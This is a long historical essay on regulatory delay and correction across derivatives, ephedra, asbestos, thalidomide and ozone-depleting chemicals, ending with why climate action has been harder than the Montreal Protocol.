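A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges. Two parties can also negotiate one privately, or "over the counter", so outsiders may not know who owes what to whom. In one common type, the credit default swap, the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay the buyer if a borrower defaults.

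In a paper published in May 1998, Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether the private derivatives market needed more disclosure and stronger safeguards against default. The commission had exempted much of this market from its rules in 1993. The paper proposed no new rules, but the Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. They feared that if the commission claimed authority over these contracts, courts might declare existing ones illegal futures, because the law required futures to trade on an exchange.

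Four months later, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous positions in derivatives, nearly collapsed, and fourteen banks rescued it with $3.6 billion. This was the kind of failure Born had warned about. The next month, Congress barred her commission from issuing new rules on the subject for about six months, and she left office in 1999. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 then removed most over-the-counter derivatives from the commission's authority and also prevented the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating them.

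The face value of these contracts grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Face value is the sum used to calculate payments, and it far exceeds what the parties can lose. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on about $500 billion of debt without holding enough cash to meet its obligations if the debt lost value. When mortgage investments lost value in 2008, the swap buyers demanded collateral that AIG could not provide, and the government eventually committed about $180 billion to support the company.

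The Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010 gave regulators the power back, twelve years after Born's paper. Dealers must now report their trades, and many contracts go through a clearinghouse, which stands between the two parties and collects collateral from both. Whether earlier rules would have prevented the crisis is uncertain. Reckless mortgage lending was a more basic cause, and members of the official inquiry disagreed about how much the 2000 law had contributed. But Born's proposed inquiry would at least have given regulators a chance to see the obligations building up.

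### Ephedra and the burden of proof

An agency with usable power may still act slowly because it must prove the harm. Americans took ephedra, an herb that contains the stimulant ephedrine, to lose weight or improve their athletic performance. Since 1938, drug makers had been required to show that new products were safe. But under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company could sell ephedra without such evidence, and the FDA had to show a "significant or unreasonable risk" to take it off the market.

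In 1997, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, the FDA proposed limiting the dose of ephedra in dietary supplements. Congress's auditors criticized the evidence, which was mostly individual case reports, and in 2000 the agency withdrew much of the proposal. Case reports cannot easily separate a product's effects from illnesses that would have happened anyway. But better evidence was hard to get, because supplement companies did not have to tell the FDA about complaints. The maker of the leading brand had told the agency it knew of no harm to customers, but in 2002 it handed over more than 14,000 records of complaints.

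In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. The FDA banned ephedra supplements the next year, seven years after it first proposed to regulate them. A federal judge in Utah rejected the ban for low doses in 2005 because the agency had not proved that those doses were dangerous, but an appeals court restored it in 2006. Congress did not change the burden of proof, but from 2007 it required companies to report serious injuries.

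### Whether narrow mandates prevent mistakes

Limits on an agency's power can prevent some of its mistakes. For example, a regulator who ignores substitutes may replace one hazard with a worse one. The Fifth Circuit had evidence that replacement brakes without asbestos might stop older cars less reliably. It also noted that one likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, whose production might cause as many as twenty cancer deaths a year without strict controls.

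Regulators have also acted against dangers that did not exist. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumors in rats. Congress blocked the ban, and later research found that the tumors arose through a process that does not occur in people. In this case, the limit on the agency's power prevented an unnecessary ban.

Regulators may rarely act against risks that prove not to be real. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) reviewed about 80 alleged false alarms and found only four cases in which regulators had done this. However, the count leaves out useful products that companies never developed for fear of regulation.

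The 1991 test protected poorly against error because it blocked the best part of the asbestos ban along with the worst. Courts could have required the EPA to consider dangerous substitutes without also requiring it to calculate the effects of every milder measure. Delaying a ban can also do more lasting harm than imposing one by mistake. An unnecessary ban hurts people who go without the product until the government lifts it, while mesothelioma caused by exposure during a delay is irreversible.

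### What closed the gaps

| Hazard | What regulators lacked | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos at work | A federal agency with general authority | Congress created OSHA in 1970 |
| Asbestos in products | A usable power to ban it | Congress amended the act in 2016 |
| Contaminated cosmetics | The power to order a recall | Congress granted it in 2022 |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | The authority removed in 2000 | Congress restored it in 2010, after the financial crisis |
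| Ephedra | Proof that satisfied the law | The FDA acted in 2004, after a well-known athlete's death, and a court agreed |

Legislation closed all the gaps in regulators' authority. Courts could uphold or narrow powers already in the law, but they could not create new ones.

Disasters gave legislators and officials a motive to act. Congress restored the power to regulate derivatives less than two years after the rescue of AIG. A regulator's warning and the near-collapse of a hedge fund had not persuaded it to act in 1998. Asbestos killed far more people than ephedra, but its victims died one at a time, decades after exposure, and no single event forced Congress to respond. The EPA got a usable power only after 25 years, once state laws had given chemical companies a reason to want federal reform.

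## Thalidomide: a drug withdrawn within days of a public warning

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as Contergan in the fall of 1957. It sold the drug without a prescription and advertised it as completely safe. Licensed firms sold it in many other countries, and pregnant women often took it for morning sickness. Taken between about 20 and 36 days after conception, it could stop a child's arms and legs from developing properly and damage the heart, eyes and ears. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of injured children at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, and many more died before birth.

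West German pharmacies stopped selling thalidomide about nine days after a doctor first warned publicly that a drug was probably injuring babies. That correction lag is far shorter than the decades for lead, tobacco and asbestos. But the nine days exclude the almost five years in which the drug harmed babies before anyone identified the cause. The first known victim was born in December 1956, before the drug's launch, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought home sample tablets.

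### The reports of nerve damage

The first harm doctors noticed was a different one, nerve damage. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, pharmacists and physicians began telling Grünenthal in April 1959 about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. That October, a neurologist named Voss asked the company whether the drug might be damaging nerves, and it replied that it knew of no such side effects. Voss described three patients at a medical congress in April 1960, and other doctors then reported more. Another neurologist, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients. Company representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay the paper. He refused, but it did not appear until May 1961. By the end of that month there were at least 1,300 known cases, and Grünenthal took steps to make the drug available only on prescription.

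Sales continued for 19 months after Voss's talk. If Grünenthal had withdrawn thalidomide in April 1960 because of the nerve damage, it would also have prevented the birth defects from every later exposure. The company had little financial reason to withdraw the drug. Its head of research, Heinrich Mückter, received at least 1% of the profits from product sales, which came to more than 1.9 million marks between 1951 and 1961, according to *Before thalidomide*.

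### Why doctors could see the birth defects

The typical injury was phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. It was so rare that a Munich gynecologist who saw a case in 1959 found no other in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. Hans-Rudolf Wiedemann, a pediatrician, saw four cases of limb deformity at his clinic in the 1950s and then 13 in ten months, about 39 times the earlier rate.

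The Sydney obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar deformities within five weeks in May and June 1961. He had never seen phocomelia at his hospital, which handled 4,000 births a year. Thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had taken, and he persuaded the hospital to stop using it five days after the third birth.

A less distinctive injury could easily have escaped notice. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that thalidomide had affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg. McBride expected about 1.5% of babies to have some malformation anyway. In a hospital like his, that is 60 babies a year, and thalidomide at the Hamburg rate would add seven. If those seven had ordinary heart defects or cleft palates, probably nobody would have noticed, because the yearly total would vary by about eight by chance.

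The short delay between exposure and visible harm also helped. A mother who took thalidomide in early pregnancy gave birth about eight months later, when she might still remember the tablets and her doctor might still have a record of them.

Even so, German doctors took more than a year to find the cause after two colleagues presented two cases from one small town in September 1960. Many women had forgotten taking a tablet or two, and some medicines contained thalidomide without naming it. When Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg pediatrician, asked one family about drugs, they listed ten but not Contergan. Another pediatrician, Weicker, found Contergan in five of 20 case histories in August 1961 but dismissed it because he believed that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such epidemic. The drug was not on sale in the United States, but a letter from Grünenthal had given the opposite impression.

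### November 1961

Two families then pointed Lenz to Contergan on consecutive days. One father suspected the drug because he had read that it damaged nerves, so the earlier reports did eventually help. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes most of what followed.

| Date in 1961 | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 11–12 | The two families tell Lenz about Contergan |
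| November 15–16 | Lenz telephones Grünenthal and then demands a withdrawal in writing |
| November 18–19 | He tells a pediatricians' conference that a drug, which he does not name, may be the cause |
| November 20–21 | Company representatives demand his evidence and warn him of legal consequences if he is wrong |
| November 24 | The company offers a warning label; state officials decide to stop sales |
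| November 26 | The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* publishes the story |
| November 27 | West German pharmacies no longer sell the drug |

Lenz told Grünenthal that it should not sell the drug until somebody had shown conclusively that it was safe. Yandell Henderson had taken the same position on leaded gasoline in 1925. Lenz admitted that he could not yet prove his case but warned that each month of delay would harm dozens more babies.

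West Germany had no effective drug regulator, but a state ministry cabled local health departments to stop sales. The newspaper story appeared two days after officials decided to do this, so it is hard to say which influenced the company more. The company also had less to lose than a year earlier, because sales had already fallen sharply after *Der Spiegel* reported doctors' doubts in August, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2012). Patients could use other sedatives, and replacing thalidomide did not require rebuilding factories or engines.

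Some experts still doubted the link in April 1962 because some women who took thalidomide had healthy children. Researchers later attributed this to when the women took the drug. The strongest proof was that the epidemic ended after the withdrawal.

Delaying thalidomide's sale to test it on pregnant animals might have revealed the danger. Grünenthal never ran such tests, although as early as 1954 researchers had given meprobamate, another new sedative, to breeding rats and examined their young. George Somers, a pharmacologist at the British distributor, began testing thalidomide this way in November 1961 and showed within five months that it deformed unborn rabbits. Earlier tests might still have missed the danger, depending on the animal used. Thalidomide kills rat embryos more often than it deforms them, and inexperienced researchers could easily miss the effect.

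### Frances Kelsey's review

The William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. Warsh (2018) writes that officials considered the application routine because of the glowing European reports. They gave the application to their newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist.

Under the law of the time, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug after sixty days unless the FDA objected. Merrell could have been selling thalidomide by mid-November 1960. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found problems. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that the clinical reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies. The reviewers told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty days, and they did so again each time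 the company sent inadequate evidence.

Kelsey did not at first suspect that thalidomide was dangerous. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, who described nerve damage in four long-term users. She reasoned that a drug that could harm an adult in a few months might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. She had also studied quinine in rabbits during the Second World War and found that a fetus could not break it down the way an adult could. So she asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe throughout pregnancy.

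Merrell had studied thalidomide in pregnant women only late in pregnancy, after the weeks when the drug could cause birth defects. The study was also worthless because the obstetrician named as its author later testified that Merrell's research director had written it. The obstetrician said he had reported his results by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf.

Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, kept pressing for approval, partly because sedatives sold best around Christmas. In September 1961 the company brought its own investigators to argue with the FDA. Kelsey recalls that when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, the investigators realized that the data did not exist and stopped criticizing the agency. On November 30, Murray called to report the German withdrawal.

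Kelsey's delay is the strongest case in the history of thalidomide for the value of extra time. It worked because Merrell could not sell the drug while she waited and because she asked for evidence on a specific danger. The burden of proof was on the company, so she could act without showing that the drug had hurt anyone. An American launch in 1960 could have injured thousands of children, since West Germany had about 5,000 injured children with less than a third of the US population.

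However, most of the evidence came from harm elsewhere. If every country had waited, there would have been no German epidemic to learn from, and only a proper study, which Merrell had refused to conduct, could have answered Kelsey's question. The delay also depended on an unusually stubborn official. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs. Another reviewer might have let the sixty days run out.

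### The tablets Merrell gave away

The law controlled the sale of drugs but let companies give unapproved ones to doctors for testing without the FDA's permission. The doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Merrell used this freedom to publicize thalidomide. It told many doctors that approval was near and that they need not bother much with records.

Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients, including 624 known to be pregnant. The FDA traced ten deformed babies to these tablets and at least seven more to thalidomide from abroad. Kelsey acknowledged that the count was probably incomplete, since doctors had kept poor records and nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended in miscarriage.

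Recalling the samples took longer than clearing the German pharmacies. Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, reached only the few dozen investigators named in its application. The FDA did not receive the full list of doctors until April 1962, and Merrell reported that its recall was complete only on July 20.

### The laws of 1938 and 1962

The law that Kelsey used was a response to an earlier disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, as a liquid for children. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing the mixture for safety. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the death toll as 71 adults and 34 children. FDA inspectors recovered more than 97% of the 240 gallons the company had made, and the rest caused all the deaths.

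The existing law, from 1906, left a mandate gap because it let companies sell new drugs without safety tests or government approval. Congress had been considering a replacement for five years. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that legislators had settled most of their arguments by 1937 but that the bill had stalled. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, less than a year after the deaths. The deaths prompted Congress to act, and it could do so quickly because it already had a bill.

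Much the same happened in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver and others had been trying to strengthen the drug laws for years. That summer *The Washington Post* reported Kelsey's role, and the public learned how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide. Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments unanimously within months. The amendments and the regulations that followed them made several changes:

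- Companies must submit safety data and a testing plan to the FDA before they try a drug on people.
- Doctors must obtain patients' consent to experimental treatment.
- Companies must show that a drug works, as well as that it is safe.
- A drug no longer wins approval automatically after sixty days.

The controls on testing addressed what had gone wrong with the American samples, but the requirement to prove effectiveness did not, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative.

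### The drug lag

Delaying new drugs saves lives when the drugs are dangerous, but people also die waiting for good ones. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. According to Econlib, he found that the average number of new drugs introduced each year fell from 43 in the decade before the amendments to 16 in the decade after. Critics called the resulting delay the "drug lag".

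Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. By his estimate, the net loss was $250–350 million a year. He found no significant gain in safety to offset it, and suggested that Americans might be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major advances.

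The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed the same. At Senate hearings in 1973, Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned two British heart drugs but said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate also included drugs nobody had developed.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, answered the challenge by comparing individual drugs in Britain and the United States. He concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, which its staff attributed largely to one very suspicious reviewer. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau conceded that some drugs available only abroad were safer or more effective than the American alternatives. Wardell acknowledged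 that the agency had improved markedly.

Peltzman predicted how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments and blamed the law for the entire shortfall, which was a weakness in his method. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules remained looser until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had other causes, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries or greater caution after thalidomide. They still estimated that the amendments had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug.

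Congress rarely hears about the costs of delaying a drug. Newspapers can photograph a deformed child, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner who could not find any congressional hearing on a failure to approve a drug, while hearings on approvals were too frequent to count. Officials who worry about blame will therefore tend to wait too long to approve drugs.

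The evidence on the drug lag is mostly about the stricter rules of 1962, so it does not show that the United States would have done better without the 1938 requirement, which had already kept thalidomide off the market. The harm a delay does also depends on the drug. Kelsey delayed another sleeping pill by 14 months, but the same delay for an effective heart drug could have killed people.

More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. The vaccines still went through large clinical trials first, so regulators saved time without giving up the power to refuse them.

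## Ozone-depleting chemicals: thirteen years from hypothesis to treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley, who had earlier introduced leaded gasoline, developed them as refrigerants with colleagues in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked, while CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, plastic foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. Nobody knew of any harm from CFCs for more than forty years after their development.

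In 1974 two chemists predicted that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. With less ozone, more people get skin cancer and cataracts. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, and rich countries had almost ended it by 1996. The governments agreed before anyone could identify a person whose cancer or cataracts CFCs had caused. By contrast, lead, tobacco, asbestos and thalidomide had all injured many people before regulators acted.

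### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet radiation splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

1. It takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
2. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

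The freed chlorine atom can then react with another ozone molecule. It can repeat this cycle tens of thousands of times before it forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride.

The process is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from its stable compounds. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone through a related cycle that doesn't need free oxygen atoms.

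### The warning of 1974 and the aerosol ban

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock sailed to Antarctica with a very sensitive detector he had invented and found CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, in the air all along the route. He thought it harmless. F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the gas would end up, and he and Mario Molina worked out the answer from laboratory data. They published it in *Nature* in June 1974, estimating that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage to the ozone layer would continue long after production stopped.

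Molina and Rowland also called for a boycott. American sales of spray cans containing CFCs fell well before any federal ban. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a history from an environmental advocacy institute, charts the boycott's effect on CFCs alongside that of the 1987 treaty. Industry representatives dismissed the prediction as an untested theory, but in 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

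In 1978 the EPA and the FDA banned CFCs from most spray cans. The EPA relied on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which later proved hard to use against asbestos. Spray cans were easy to regulate because cheap propellants such as butane, or a simple pump, could replace CFCs. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans.

The aerosol bans partly slowed CFC production. World output of the two main CFCs fell by almost a fifth between 1974 and 1982, but growing demand for refrigeration, air conditioning and foam brought it back near its old level by 1987. Producers did little in that time to develop substitutes, and DuPont largely stopped its research on them around 1980, when the political pressure eased. The scientific case also seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs eventually to destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but after new measurements of reaction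 rates its estimate fell to 2–4% by 1984.

Diplomats kept negotiating during these years, and in March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

### The measurements at Halley Bay

British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay, an Antarctic research station, since 1957. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths it absorbs weakly. The results are in Dobson units, and a hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at ground-level pressure.

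In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that average October ozone had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. A third of the ozone was disappearing each spring, and no model had predicted anything like it. Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 units (Kovac 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

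An American satellite had recorded the same losses, but NASA's software flagged readings below 180 units as possible errors. When scientists checked those readings against data from a ground station at the South Pole, the station's data wrongly showed normal levels. The satellite team worked out what had happened only after the British had submitted their paper. The British, by contrast, had a 27-year record from one place and knew how their instrument behaved.

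In August and September 1987, NASA flew a research plane into the Antarctic ozone hole. Its instruments showed ozone falling sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, which was the strongest evidence yet that chlorine was responsible. One of the flights that showed this most clearly took place on September 16, the day that 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer.

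### A weak treaty that governments strengthened

The 1987 protocol required countries only to halve their CFC consumption, which was too little. In the late 1980s, the world was emitting roughly 400,000 metric tons of CFC-12, the most common refrigerant, each year, and natural processes were removing roughly 90,000. Half the emissions would still have been more than twice the removal, so the amount in the atmosphere would have kept rising.

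| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in rich countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000, with a few exemptions |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996, with a few exemptions |

Poorer countries had until 2010. At later meetings, countries also tightened limits on the first generation of substitutes, which still damage ozone, though less. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, says countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

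The correction lag depends on what counts as the correction. The treaty came 13 years after the 1974 paper, but it did not itself reduce the harm. Rich countries ended most production about 22 years after the paper, and chlorine over Antarctica stopped increasing after about 26. By any of these measures, the correction came faster than for leaded gasoline.

### Explanations with good support

The case for long-running measurement is strong. Without the Halley Bay record, scientists would have seen the hole later or mistaken it for a normal feature of the Antarctic spring. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) credits continuous monitoring with helping governments judge whether the treaty was working and revise it. But early knowledge also came from laboratory results, which Molina and Rowland used to predict the harm before anyone could observe it, and a slowdown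 helps this kind of learning most.

The treaty's design explains how a 50% cut became a ban so quickly. Expert panels must assess the evidence at least every four years. If the evidence points to greater danger, governments can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change then binds every member without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. The diplomats of 1987 could therefore agree on a modest cut without settling how dangerous CFCs were, and return to the subject when they knew more.

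A fund for poorer countries removed another obstacle. China and India refused to join the treaty at first, because rich countries had caused most of the damage and their companies would sell the substitutes. In 1990 rich countries agreed to pay the extra cost of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Four international agencies, including the World Bank, carry out most of the fund's projects (WMO, *Expanding the Watch*). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years.

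The effect of trade penalties is harder to measure. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and they restricted imports from those countries of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Any country that stayed out would lose markets as others joined. The economist Scott Barrett considers this threat essential because it stopped countries from gaining by staying out. South Korea, which exported electronics and appliances, joined in 1992 after holding back. Members hardly ever had to impose the penalties, so the evidence for their importance is mostly what governments feared.

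Domestic law also put pressure on the United States, the largest producer. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate anything that could reasonably be expected to endanger the ozone layer. As it had over leaded gasoline, the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the agency for failing to act, and a settlement required a decision by late 1987. American companies could expect limits at home and preferred a treaty that would limit their foreign competitors too.

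### Explanations that historians dispute

Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that it had little effect on the talks, because nobody yet knew what caused it and the negotiators deliberately set it aside. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in 1994 that the hole made governments far more willing to act on uncertain evidence. The two accounts are partly compatible, since diplomats could set the hole aside during the talks while it worried voters and ministers at home. The hole clearly influenced the stricter rules of 1990 and 1992, because by then scientists had shown that chlorine caused it.

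DuPont's motives are also in dispute. In September 1986 the company announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a chance to replace a cheap product with more profitable ones that fewer competitors could make. Edward Parson, in a 2003 history of the treaty, doubts that DuPont had a decisive lead in substitutes.

DuPont's behavior in March 1988 suggests that evidence also mattered. Early that month, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 15 an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the Northern Hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived, and nine days later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. But DuPont also had unusually little money to lose. CFCs accounted for only about 2% of its revenue and it could hope to sell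 the replacements, whereas the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation depended on its lead additive.

The small number of producers made talks simpler. Five companies made all American CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's. Having few producers does not explain much by itself, because a few companies also made most of America's tobacco products and leaded gasoline, and their small number helped them coordinate their resistance.

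Substitutes for CFCs made it easier to tighten the rules, but they are often given too much credit, because the rules had helped to produce them. Companies could easily replace CFCs in spray cans in 1978, but in 1987 nobody was producing a good substitute on a commercial scale for use in refrigerators and car air conditioners. The first large plants for HFC-134a, which became the main replacement, opened only after the treaty had guaranteed a market for it. Electronics manufacturers, who had considered CFC solvents indispensable, found that they could clean many circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Parson argues that the treaty's technical panels, on which industry engineers shared what they had learned, sped up such discoveries.

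### The CFC-11 emissions found in 2018

By 2010 the treaty had banned almost all production of CFC-11, which was used mainly in foam insulation. Old foam and refrigerators continued to leak it. Its concentration in the atmosphere fell steadily until about 2012, then more slowly.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. They estimated emissions from how fast the amount in the atmosphere was changing. In 2012 the atmosphere held about 5.4 million metric tons of the gas, and natural processes destroy about one part in 52 each year, or 104,000 tons. With emissions of about 54,000 tons a year, the total should fall by 50,000 tons a year. Montzka's team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, which would reduce the yearly fall to 37,000 tons, or by about a quarter. The actual fall slowed by about half, probably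 in part because the circulation of the stratosphere had also changed.

A change in atmospheric circulation could have misled the researchers, so they looked for other signs of a new source. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, and the gap between northern and southern concentrations of CFC-11 had grown by half. The new emissions therefore came from the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, concentrations of CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants, which suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

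Measurements from two stations closer to the source, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, helped narrow down its location. Matthew Rigby and colleagues picked out the hours when CFC-11 rose above its background level and used weather models to calculate where the air had been in the preceding days. In May 2019 they reported that yearly emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tons, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That rise accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase.

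In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper. China increased inspections and prosecuted some producers, but officials reported finding far too little illegal production to explain the measurements. It is still unclear who made most of the gas.

Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before 2013. According to Axios' *UN report* (2023), the decline was significant enough to put the ozone layer back on course for recovery. The correction came about a year after Montzka's warning, although the emissions had by then continued for about five years.

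Most of the conditions for a quick correction already existed. China had banned the chemical, foam makers had legal substitutes, and no government defended the illegal producers. The missing condition was knowledge that someone was breaking the rules, which the monitoring stations supplied. If governments had closed the stations after banning CFCs, extra time would not have revealed the source.

The location of the source was also lucky, because few stations measure these gases near India, Africa or South America. That gap is one reason researchers could not trace all of the increase. At their meeting in November 2026, governments discussed adding stations in such regions but could not agree on the arrangements, or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Atmospheric measurements already show more of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 than countries report emitting, and in response governments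 were encouraged at the meeting to share their data voluntarily. The network of ground stations that tracks ozone itself is shrinking (Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026)).

### Why recovery takes decades

CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average. If all emissions stopped today, about 38% of the gas would remain after 50 years (e^(−50/52)). For CFC-12, which lasts about 102 years, about 61% would remain.

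The UN's 2022 assessment estimated that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to current policies, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Antarctic date is 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The next full assessment, for 2026, is due at the end of this year.

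The Antarctic ozone hole varies so much from year to year that someone with only two years of data could wrongly conclude that the treaty had failed. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The amount of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometers at the height of the season. NOAA attributes this to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and reports that the hole would have been even larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

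Recovery could also take longer than the 2022 estimates. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or raw materials for other chemicals. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), governments assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape and that production would decline, but production grew and more escaped. Eliminating these emissions could bring chlorine over the middle latitudes back to its 1980 level almost four years earlier, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstocks and spacecraft debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade. Governments can end the exemption, but that would affect companies that make widely used plastics and refrigerants.

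### Why climate change has been harder

Climate scientists also had long-running measurements. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in 1958, a year after the ozone record at Halley Bay began. Governments also copied parts of the ozone treaties, adopting a general convention in 1992 and then the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding limits for rich countries. Yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1997.

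The biggest difference was cost. In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. The EPA had expected the Montreal Protocol to cost $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. For Kyoto, a prominent estimate put the costs at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. Later estimates of climate damage are much higher, but these figures help explain why the United States led the ozone talks and never ratified Kyoto. CFCs were a minor product for a few chemical companies, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and supported entire national economies.

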